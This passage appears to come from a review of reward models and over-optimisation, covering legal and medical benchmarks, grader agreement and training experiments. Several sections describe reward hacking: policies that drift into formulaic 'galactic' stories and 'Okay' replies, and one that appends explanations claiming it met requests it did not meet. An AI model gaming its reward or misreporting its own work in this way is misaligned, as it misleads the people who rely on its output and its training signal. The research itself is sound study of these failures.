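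This order may not reflect what the reward models favour. Scores have no fixed scale, and a model whose scores for all the answers are nearly equal will produce nearly equal percentages. On a question with two answers, it would match a group that splits 50 to 50 almost perfectly and a group that splits 90 to 10 poorly, even if it favoured neither answer. That would explain why groups with strong, uniform views seem badly represented. Comparing only which answer each model scores highest would avoid the problem.

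Elle also tried specifying whose opinion the reward models should represent, for instance by adding a short description of the person. This had very little effect and often made the match slightly worse. A reward model that hasn't learned how preferences vary with the reader may not be able to use this information. All seven models date from 2023, so newer ones could respond differently.

### Preferences that predate the raters

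Some of a reward model's cultural leanings come from the language model it started as, rather than from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-token answer to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

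They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

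To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models from which the reward models were built. Rearranging the formula for the optimum of training with a KL penalty gives the score that would turn one model into another:

score(y) = β × log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + a constant

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. The logarithm can be large for answers that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers set β to 1, dropped the constant and multiplied the result by the average of the two probabilities. If one model gives a nonsense word a chance of one in a billion and the other one in a million, the logarithm is 6.9, but the weighted score is almost zero.

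With a small Gemma model as π₁ and a small Llama model as π₂, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models. The difference was already present in versions of the models trained only to predict text, before any rater had compared their responses.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both model families on identical comparisons, and the difference was surprisingly persistent when they varied the source and amount of data. The study used one-word answers, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a letter of condolence or advice about family duty. Still, a developer who recruits raters from the right community could end up with a reward model that leans towards independence or towards family ties because of its base model.

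## Benchmark tests on professional knowledge

Some professional questions have answers that can be looked up, as questions about customs do, and others have more than one good answer, as requests for stories do. A statute has one official text, but two competent lawyers can draft quite different pleadings from the same file. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of question with 1,331 pairs of answers to mostly Chinese legal tasks.

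The tasks fall into five levels. Knowledge tasks require information such as the text of a statute. Understanding tasks require a summary or timeline of a legal document, and analysis tasks cover evidence and disputed issues. In many decision tasks, the answer is the prison sentence in a criminal case. Drafting tasks require whole documents, such as indictments and defence pleadings.

### How the benchmark picks the better answer

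About 30 language models wrote the answers, and people with legal training wrote a rubric for each task. For three of the 41 kinds of task, a formula scored the answers. A predicted prison sentence, for example, lost one point out of 100 for every month it differed from the reference answer. For the other tasks, which supply 86% of the pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers against the rubric. The researchers paired answers whose scores clearly differed. Five master's students in law then compared the answers, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if the student chose the same winner as the automatic scoring.

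In a double-blind check on a small sample, two students agreed with each other on 79% of pairs, and students agreed with the automatic scoring about as often. Dropping the pairs on which students and Gemini disagreed probably removed many of the hardest cases. It also removed every case in which a student noticed something that Gemini had missed, and a language-model judge would be most likely to fail on those. The benchmark may therefore overstate how well such judges perform.

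This problem is probably worst for drafting, where the documents were so long that the students also received Gemini's reasons for its scores. This may be why two students agreed on 96% of the drafting pairs in the check, compared with 65% of the analysis pairs.

### Large judges, small reward models and a legal specialist

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 86.9%, and the best scalar reward model reached 78.1%. The table shows some of the 38 models tested.

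| Model | Type | All pairs | Knowledge | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | judge | 86.9% | 91.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | judge | 83.7% | 93.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | generative | 78.3% | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 78.1% | 77.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | judge | 76.6% | 75.5% | 71.4% |
| LegalOne-8B | judge, specialised in law | 74.7% | 83.5% | 54.8% |
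| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | judge | 67.4% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | scalar | 67.0% | 61.4% | 73.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose language models are the most robust judges of legal answers, and suggest that reward models do worse because they lack legal training data. Model size may matter more than training data. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than Qwen3-8B, a judge of the same size from the same family, and the two Llama models in the table are about equal. These results give little reason to think that scalar models are worse at law than judges of similar size.

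Legal specialisation gave LegalOne-8B no overall advantage, but its scores varied widely between levels. It beat Qwen3-8B by 8 points on knowledge and trailed it by almost 17 on drafting, where it scored close to chance. With only 124 drafting pairs, each score could be off by about 9 points, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. LegalOne-8B seems to have more legal knowledge than Qwen3-8B but to be worse at recognising a good indictment.

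Training on legal comparisons had mixed results. The researchers made 39,000 pairs by having GPT-5.2 score answers to legal questions with access to the reference answer. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% as a judge with thinking switched on. Training it as a generative reward model raised this to 79.0%, but a scalar version scored only 73.0%. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 65.8% to 70.8% as a generative model and 72.6% as a scalar one. Training on stories produced much larger gains, of about 20 points, on the creative writing benchmarks.

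Scores on LegalRewardBench also predicted which reward models would pick better answers in best-of-4 sampling. Ten reward models each chose among four answers by a small language model to questions from two other legal benchmarks. Their order on LegalRewardBench matched the quality of their choices almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, even the best reward model raised the average score only from 51.0 without selection to 54.3, and the test used only 50 questions from each benchmark. The older Skywork model, which was right on 67% of the LegalRewardBench pairs, did no better than no selection.

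### What a reference answer adds

A judge may choose the wrong answer because it lacks legal knowledge, or because it has that knowledge but compares the answers badly. Huang and colleagues helped separate these causes by giving five judges the reference answer along with the two candidates. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 86.9% to 91.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. The table below shows the average results across all five judges.

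| Level | Pairs | Without reference | With reference | Smallest and largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 82.8% | 89.9% | +1 to +14 |
| Understanding | 228 | 73.6% | 81.4% | +3 to +12 |
| Analysis | 377 | 83.6% | 86.0% | +1 to +5 |
| Decision | 296 | 79.9% | 89.3% | +6 to +15 |
| Drafting | 124 | 75.2% | 75.8% | −5 to +6 |

The reference helped every judge at every level except drafting, where GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 did worse with it. Kimi-K2.5 had the larger drop, but it amounts to six or seven pairs, so it could be chance. On average, the reference made little difference in drafting.

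Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain many of the errors on knowledge tasks. A judge that can't recall the text of a statute will struggle to tell a correct recitation from a plausible invention, unless it can check the answer against a reference. A reference is less useful when the task is to draft an indictment, because it shows only one good way to write the document. Each candidate will differ from it in many ways, and more facts would not help the judge decide which differences matter.

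The gain on decision tasks is weaker evidence of legal knowledge than it seems. Nearly half of these pairs ask for a prison sentence, and the formula labelled the answer closer to the reference as the winner. If the reference is 36 months and the candidates predict 30 and 48, a judge that can see the reference needs only subtraction, while even an excellent criminal lawyer without it would sometimes pick the wrong one. The legal annotators also used the reference answers when they wrote the rubrics, so at every level a judge with the reference sees part of what determined the label.

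Prompt length could also explain the result. Prompts for drafting tasks are on average 27 times as long as those for knowledge tasks, so adding a full reference document may have given the judges too much to read. A test with short drafting tasks, such as writing a single contract clause, would show whether length was the problem.

A related experiment supports the idea that the judges lacked information. The same five judges wrote their own rubric for each task before choosing, which gave them no new facts. Accuracy changed by about a point or less for four of them, but the fifth, Kimi-K2.5, fell by 9 points overall and by almost 19 on drafting. Huang and colleagues think model-written rubrics tend to list general virtues such as clarity and completeness, whereas the legal annotators named the specific points an answer needed.

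### Expert rubrics as tests of graders

Researchers can also use an expert rubric to test a language model as a grader. Experts and the model each decide whether the same response meets each criterion, and researchers count how often they agree. This is easier to interpret than agreement on an overall preference, because each disagreement concerns one criterion.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in finance and law, with 19,356 scoring criteria. The 182 contributors had law degrees, financial qualifications or at least six years of experience, and they took many questions from their own work. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. In one task, about how a bank can stay above its required liquidity ratio during a market shock, a response earns 10 points for correctly stating the formula for the ratio. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing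 an irrelevant section of the tax code.

A response's score is the total weight of the criteria that apply to it, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and a penalty of 5. A response that earns the 10 and the 3 but also incurs the penalty scores (10 + 3 − 5)/20, or 0.4. Other experts reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them.

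Simple agreement can be misleading here because responses usually meet most of the criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench is a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. In a set of physicians' verdicts from it, 77% are "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time. Researchers therefore use macro F1, which measures how well a grader identifies "met" and "not met" verdicts separately, then averages the two scores. The grader that always answers "met" would score about 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 for the same reason.

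On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts agreed at a macro F1 of 0.81. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each agreed with the experts at 0.80, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.77. Agreement is lower in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives a figure of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and notes that the model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

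More recent figures suggest that graders still agree with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, includes a check on 52 of the original English cases, where agreement was 0.67 between graders and physicians and 0.73 among physicians. On the Japanese version, agreement between two physicians was 0.76.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find the source of the disagreement. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each case being one criterion applied to one response. Unlike the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, they differed little in strictness, and the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. They disagreed most, on 30% of cases, about whether a response had sought the necessary information, which is the part of expertise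 a fact-checker would find hardest to assess.

Some of this disagreement looks avoidable. When a conversation left out relevant context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as in clear cases. Medical questions without a settled answer produced no more disagreement than clear cases. Adding the missing details to the test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

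Agreement among language models is a poor substitute for agreement with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubric wording made language-model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A grader with a rubric has an easier job than a reward model in training, because an expert has already decided what to look for. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this help matters by having three language models grade answers to 490 medical questions, using rubrics of varying detail. Each question had a correct answer and a false but convincing one, and the models graded both. Accuracy depended heavily on which model did the grading when the rubric was general, but differed less between models when a detailed rubric listed the expected facts.

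Most of the benefit of the detailed rubrics came from their fact-checking criteria. When Farrow and colleagues removed these criteria, pairwise accuracy on the false answers that were hardest to spot fell from 79% to 66%, counting a tie as half, and ties rose from 4% of pairs to 39%. As with the reference answers in LegalRewardBench, the graders did better when they were given the relevant facts.

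But the rubric's author can't anticipate every error. The researchers next had a model that hadn't seen the rubric insert one error into each of OpenAI o3's responses to questions from HealthBench, its professional version and *LiveMedBench* (2026). The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. The altered response often received the same score as the original. In one example, the altered response recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

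Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench responses. In 80% of their reviews, they said that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The test is designed to be difficult for rubrics, since a single changed fact can affect the score only if some criterion covers it. But a single wrong fact, such as a dangerous dose, can be a serious error. Adding criteria for known types of error caught more of them but also flagged some of the original responses.

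These results concern graders that check answers against a written list. A scalar reward model has no such list and gives only a single score. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a single score unsuitable for medicine because accuracy, safety and empathy can vary independently.

### Jargon and vagueness

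A reward model that can't check the facts may rely on signs of expertise instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites so that both versions contain whatever other changes GPT-4o tends to make. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure, while the version with jargon says that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

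Four scalar reward models and groups of three people chose between the versions, with about 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models preferred the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, while the majority of raters did so 21% of the time. For longer answers, the figures were 60% and 34%. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They preferred list structure in about 90% of cases, but so did people.

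The reward models and the raters disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. If they had chosen independently at rates of 48% and 21%, they would have disagreed on about 49%. The reward models' choices therefore gave essentially no information about which technical answers people would prefer.

Jargon can be mistaken for expertise because specialists tend to use more technical terms than amateurs. A rater who prefers the better-informed answer will therefore often choose the one with more of these terms. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind these reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54% of the time. The difference is slight and may reflect good judgement, but the comparisons don't record the raters' reasons. A reward model can lower its training penalty by rewarding jargon, whether or not the content is sound.

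Vagueness probably affects ratings in a different way. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague claims less than specific ones because vague claims are harder to prove false. For example, an answer that recommends "an appropriate dose" can't get the dose wrong. A vague answer can also look thorough because it can mention many aspects of a subject in the space a specific answer needs to explain one.

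The human ratings have some weaknesses. The jargon test used general questions and crowdworkers, although GPT-4o was instructed to write for technically proficient readers. A cardiologist might well prefer the technical version. In the vagueness test, three of the researchers rated answers to questions about language processing research. The vague answer in the published example is also organised as short points with headings, so the reward models could have favoured it partly because of their strong preference for structure.

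The researchers then tried to correct the preference for jargon. They took 750 comparisons in which neither answer contained any, had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these pairs and 250 ordinary ones. After this training, the reward models chose jargon about 22% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. The training could go too far, because the answer with added jargon is always the rejected one in the new pairs, even where a specialist would want the jargon. The training hardly changed the reward models' average scores on RewardBench, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would not have noticed the preference or its removal.

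## Training experiments: what happens to the text as the score rises

A benchmark shows which of two existing answers a reward model prefers. Training pushes the policy to write new text that scores higher, including text unlike anything in the benchmark. To find out when quality stops rising with the score, researchers have to measure quality repeatedly during training, which would take more human judgements than most can afford.

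In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, then optimised against each proxy and graded the resulting text with the gold model.

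### The rise and fall of the gold score

The proxy score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two short formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score is 0, then

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

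Here a sets how fast the gold score improves, and b sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

The gold score peaks where its rate of change is 0. For best-of-n sampling, the rate is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the rate is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d. The improvement is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

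For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 16 responses, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8, so d is about 1.35. The table shows the gold score if a is 1 and b is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

| Responses (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
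| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 16 responses, and the decline after the peak is slow. With reinforcement learning, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at about 1.0 when the KL divergence is 16, and falls to 0.24 when it is 100. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

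Policies trained against larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

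Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Then the gold score rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, like Wang and colleagues, attribute the fall mainly to text that differs from the proxy's training data.

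A developer also needs to know how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 11.5 to 13.8, which allows only about 10% more improvement if we ignore constants.

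### Qualities that the gold model also lacks

Experiments that use a gold model can reveal only the faults that the gold model detects. If it gives no weight to originality, training on its labels won't teach the proxy to reward originality. Optimisation could then make every story more predictable without changing the proxy score or the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their experiments is that they measure the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

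The best-of-n example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each unit of d also reduces originality by 0.4 points, a loss the gold model does not measure. The real benefit to readers is then d(0.6 − 0.25d), which peaks at about 10 responses instead of 148. With 148 responses, the gold score improves by 1.00, but the real benefit is only 0.20. With 1,000, readers would do no better than with a single response chosen at random.

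The curves are therefore evidence that over-optimisation happens, but they can't show when originality, cultural sensitivity or expertise begins to decline. Finding that point requires reward models trained on human judgements and a separate measure of the text.

### Galactic stories and counsellors who say "Okay"

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran two such experiments, each starting from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, the policy wrote short stories for 12,414 LitBench prompts and was trained against LitBench's scalar reward model, which had been trained on Reddit votes. In the second, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' judgements.

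They tested the policies on two outside benchmarks as training went on. EQ-Bench Creative Writing grades 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. MindEval grades conversations with simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 6.

Both reward model scores rose steadily over 200 training steps, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The creative writing score dropped from 58.9 to 54.8, and the counselling score from 3.69 to 3.37.

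The text became much more uniform during training. By the end, almost every story written for a new set of prompts contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. About 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. The share of the policy's written reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from also grew from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model did not score the reasoning.

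A single galactic story may be good, but the reward model scores each story separately, so it can't detect that the policy has written the same kind of story for all the other prompts. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that pure reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is sound. The collapse therefore doesn't show that Reddit voters were wrong to like space stories.

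In counselling, the decline was mostly in style. MindEval averages five grades, and the one for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training. That drop accounts for half of the total decline. The grade for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54, so the policy seems to have kept most of its professional knowledge as it became formulaic.

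In one example, a patient says that prayer is all they can do about stress. The trained policy begins with "Okay, I hear you", lists the patient's worries, and ends by asking whether they want to talk about something else or keep going. Nothing in the reply is false, and a psychologist who read only this reply might accept it. But a patient who got replies in this form every time would probably find them tiresome.

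### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues propose Dynalize, a method that looks for such habits while training is under way and penalises them. The reward becomes

reward = reward model score − λ × number of active penalties that apply

with λ set to 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler, asks several questions at once and offers a menu of options. If there is a penalty for each habit, its reward is −0.1. A plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers no penalties keeps its 0.9, so training now favours it.

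Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and sees which ones the reward model scored above average for their prompt. It looks for undesirable patterns in the high-scoring responses and may add one penalty to a list. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the list. A penalty is dropped when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

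The method produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Some of the story penalties were for obvious faults, such as garbled fragments and repeated plots. Others were for clichés, including sceptics who change their minds at once, overlong sentimental endings and final twists that reveal a hidden hero. Fein and colleagues had found that Reddit readers often preferred stories with an unexpected twist, but if a policy learns to add a twist to every story, readers will soon expect it.

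The table compares training on the reward model alone with training that also used the penalties.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

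Policies trained with the penalties scored lower on the reward models but higher on the benchmarks, though their benchmark scores still fell slightly after peaking. Their counselling replies triggered fewer than two of the 20 penalties on average, compared with more than four after training on the reward model alone.

Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it has appeared. Replies starting with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as before until a penalty covered them. Dynalize also can't add a quality that the reward model fails to reward. If neither the reward model nor the penalties favour an original plot over a merely inoffensive one, training doesn't push the policy towards originality.

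### Who scores the outside benchmarks

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, graded both benchmarks and simulated the patients in MindEval. The policy trained with penalties had therefore learned to avoid what the model grading it tends to mark down, which could explain part of its lead.

To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations. Late in training, the policy with penalties led by 0.46 points in one model's grades and 0.64 in the other's, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. In both new sets of grades, the other policy also declined after its peak. They did not run this check on the stories, and no human readers graded either policy.

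The decline under the reward model alone is less open to this objection, because GLM 5.2 had no part in that training. But it is still a disagreement between two models, and GLM 5.2 may be wrong rather than the reward model, which learned from people's choices. In LongJudgeBench's tests, GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the examiner, agreed with trained raters on only 59% of creative writing pairs. Averaging the grades of 96 stories reduces random error but does not remove any consistent preference the examiner has.

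Some of the counselling penalties also seem debatable. One applies to replies that spend three or more sentences restating what the patient said before asking a question. This is an ordinary counselling technique, and the reward model had learned from psychologists. Only other psychologists could judge whether GLM 5.2 is right to treat something those psychologists liked as a fault.

The word counts don't depend on any judge. Nearly every story contained "galactic", which is a loss of variety by any standard, so the evidence that the writing narrowed is strong. It is less certain how much worse a single story became for its reader.

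### Correcting the reward model

An alternative is to teach the reward model about the habits and train again, which Baldo and colleagues tried for counselling. They made about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the original 30,000 or so training examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected reply triggered at least one.

The new reward model's pairwise accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one. Training a policy against it again made the MindEval score rise and then fall, while the reward model score kept rising. The policy had mostly found different habits to exploit.

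As with the jargon correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the unchanged accuracy shows how little a standard test reveals about this problem.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once and used language models, not psychologists, to decide which replies had faults, so their experiment does not show that correction is hopeless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that replacing the reward model with a fresh one k times during reinforcement learning adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same each time, which nobody has shown for judgements of writing or counselling.

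In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal states as an extra input. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But each new training pair consists of the responses to a prompt that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. These updates may help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy's writing, but they add no new human judgement, so a reward model that can't recognise tact has no way to learn it.

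### Padding and self-praise

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of reward hacking in Chinese writing tasks. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model against a scalar reward model trained on about 200,000 comparisons. The policy began to append explanations of how well its response met the request, sometimes even when the response did not meet it.

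The table shows the average length of responses and of these explanations. The paper doesn't give the unit.

| Model | Response | Explanation | Explanation as a share of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained against a generative reward model (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Trained on example responses only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

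Some of the policy's writing became unreadable under the scalar reward model, but the policy still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, the highest of any model in the study. Jia and colleagues also scored it with a second reward model, trained on judgements of responses to their own test prompts. There it got 2.83, compared with 3.84 for Writing-Zero. An outside benchmark can therefore miss even an obvious collapse, so a steady benchmark score during training is weak evidence that the writing is still good.

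Besides a generative reward model, Writing-Zero used a different training algorithm, which compares each response with another from the same group and gives it a reward of either 1 or −1. A response that exploits the reward model therefore can't earn more than 1, whereas a scalar model might give it an extremely high score. This limit may have helped as much as the generative model's written criticism, so the comparison doesn't show that generative reward models are safer in general.

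The starting model mattered too. When Jia and colleagues began with a model already trained on example responses, training with the scalar reward model raised its score on their own test from 3.31 to 3.69, and training with the generative reward model raised it to 3.93. In a human comparison of the two resulting models on 166 prompts, the one trained with the generative reward model won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

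### Every story ends at a wedding

In an older case, a policy collapsed onto one theme but its text stayed readable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a team at OpenAI under Paul Christiano accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story to a wedding party, however the story began. The transitions were usually plausible, though in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began another about a wedding.

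Dharna and colleagues suggest that raters had consistently judged wedding stories to be very positive. Christiano's explanation is that a weak sentiment model is much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. People might find a wedding and a reunion equally cheerful, but the model might give the wedding a 99% probability of being positive and the reunion only 90%. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the wedding gets 4.6 and the reunion 2.2. With β at 1, the formula for the optimum of training then multiplies the wedding's likelihood relative to the reunion's by about 11.

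The same could happen with cultural or professional qualities. A reward model may recognise a culture's most familiar sign of respect more confidently than a subtle one, and a policy trained against it would then use the familiar sign everywhere. The wedding case is only an anecdote, first told in a 2022 blog post, though its resemblance to the galactic stories makes it more credible. The testers used only prompts from fiction.

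A KL penalty prevents cruder failures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a policy trained on positive sentiment without the penalty wrote gibberish full of words like "easily" and "Love", which the sentiment model rated 99.97% positive. Weddings are harder to prevent because they are normal in fiction and so incur only a small penalty.

Training can still change a chatbot's style after developers remove one bias from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot on a reward model that predicted whether users would react to a reply with "love". The researchers made sure that this reward model had little preference for length. Replies stayed about as long as before, but they became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks.

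### Whether pairwise accuracy predicts a good training signal

Developers cannot rely on pairwise accuracy alone to choose a reward model for training. In *Writing-Zero*, the scalar reward model chose the preferred response in 64.7% of creative writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the generative model, but the base model wrote worse after training against the scalar model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a more accurate reward model is not necessarily more useful for training. The policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. If those scores are nearly equal, training is slow, even if they rank the responses perfectly. The table gives an invented example with four responses, from worst to best.

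| Reward model | Scores, from worst response to best | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 100% |
| B | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 83% |

Reward model B gets one of the six pairs wrong, but it makes the best response stand out far more clearly, so a policy trained on its scores would initially improve faster. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. The paper also proves that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, because the same reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly.

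This result is about how fast the policy learns, not how far training can safely go. Its practical importance also depends on the algorithm. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which would make the updates from A and B about equally large, but Baldo and colleagues leave this step out. The theory does suggest that training could also neglect originality if a reward model ranked original stories higher every time, but by too little for the policy to learn much from it.

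Other evidence suggests that accuracy is useful if the test fits the task. CARB scores predicted which reward models would lead to better answers to cultural questions when used in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. But their reward models all learned from one gold model, so their blind spots probably differed less than those of reward models from different developers would.

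Low accuracy on the relevant quality is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result. The comparisons use text written before training, while the problems appear in text the policy writes later. A better test would include responses from policies already trained against the reward model and have people judge which were better.

### Ensembles of reward models

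If a policy exploits the errors of one reward model, a developer could train several and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed two cautious ways to do this. One uses the lowest score from any of the models. The other takes the average score and subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance between the models' scores.

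Suppose three reward models give one story scores of 4, 4 and 1, and another story 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. Ranking the stories by average score puts the first ahead, at 3.0 against 2.6. Ranking them by lowest score puts the second ahead, at 2.5 against 1. Using the lowest score makes sense if the models' disagreement is a sign that the first story is unlike anything in the training data.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such cautious combinations can reduce over-optimisation substantially, especially when the labels are noisy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that the benefit was larger when the members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in the randomness of later training. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because every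 member made similar errors.

Shared errors limit the benefit of averaging reward models. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6. Averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.5, because averaging does not shrink the part of the error that all the models share.

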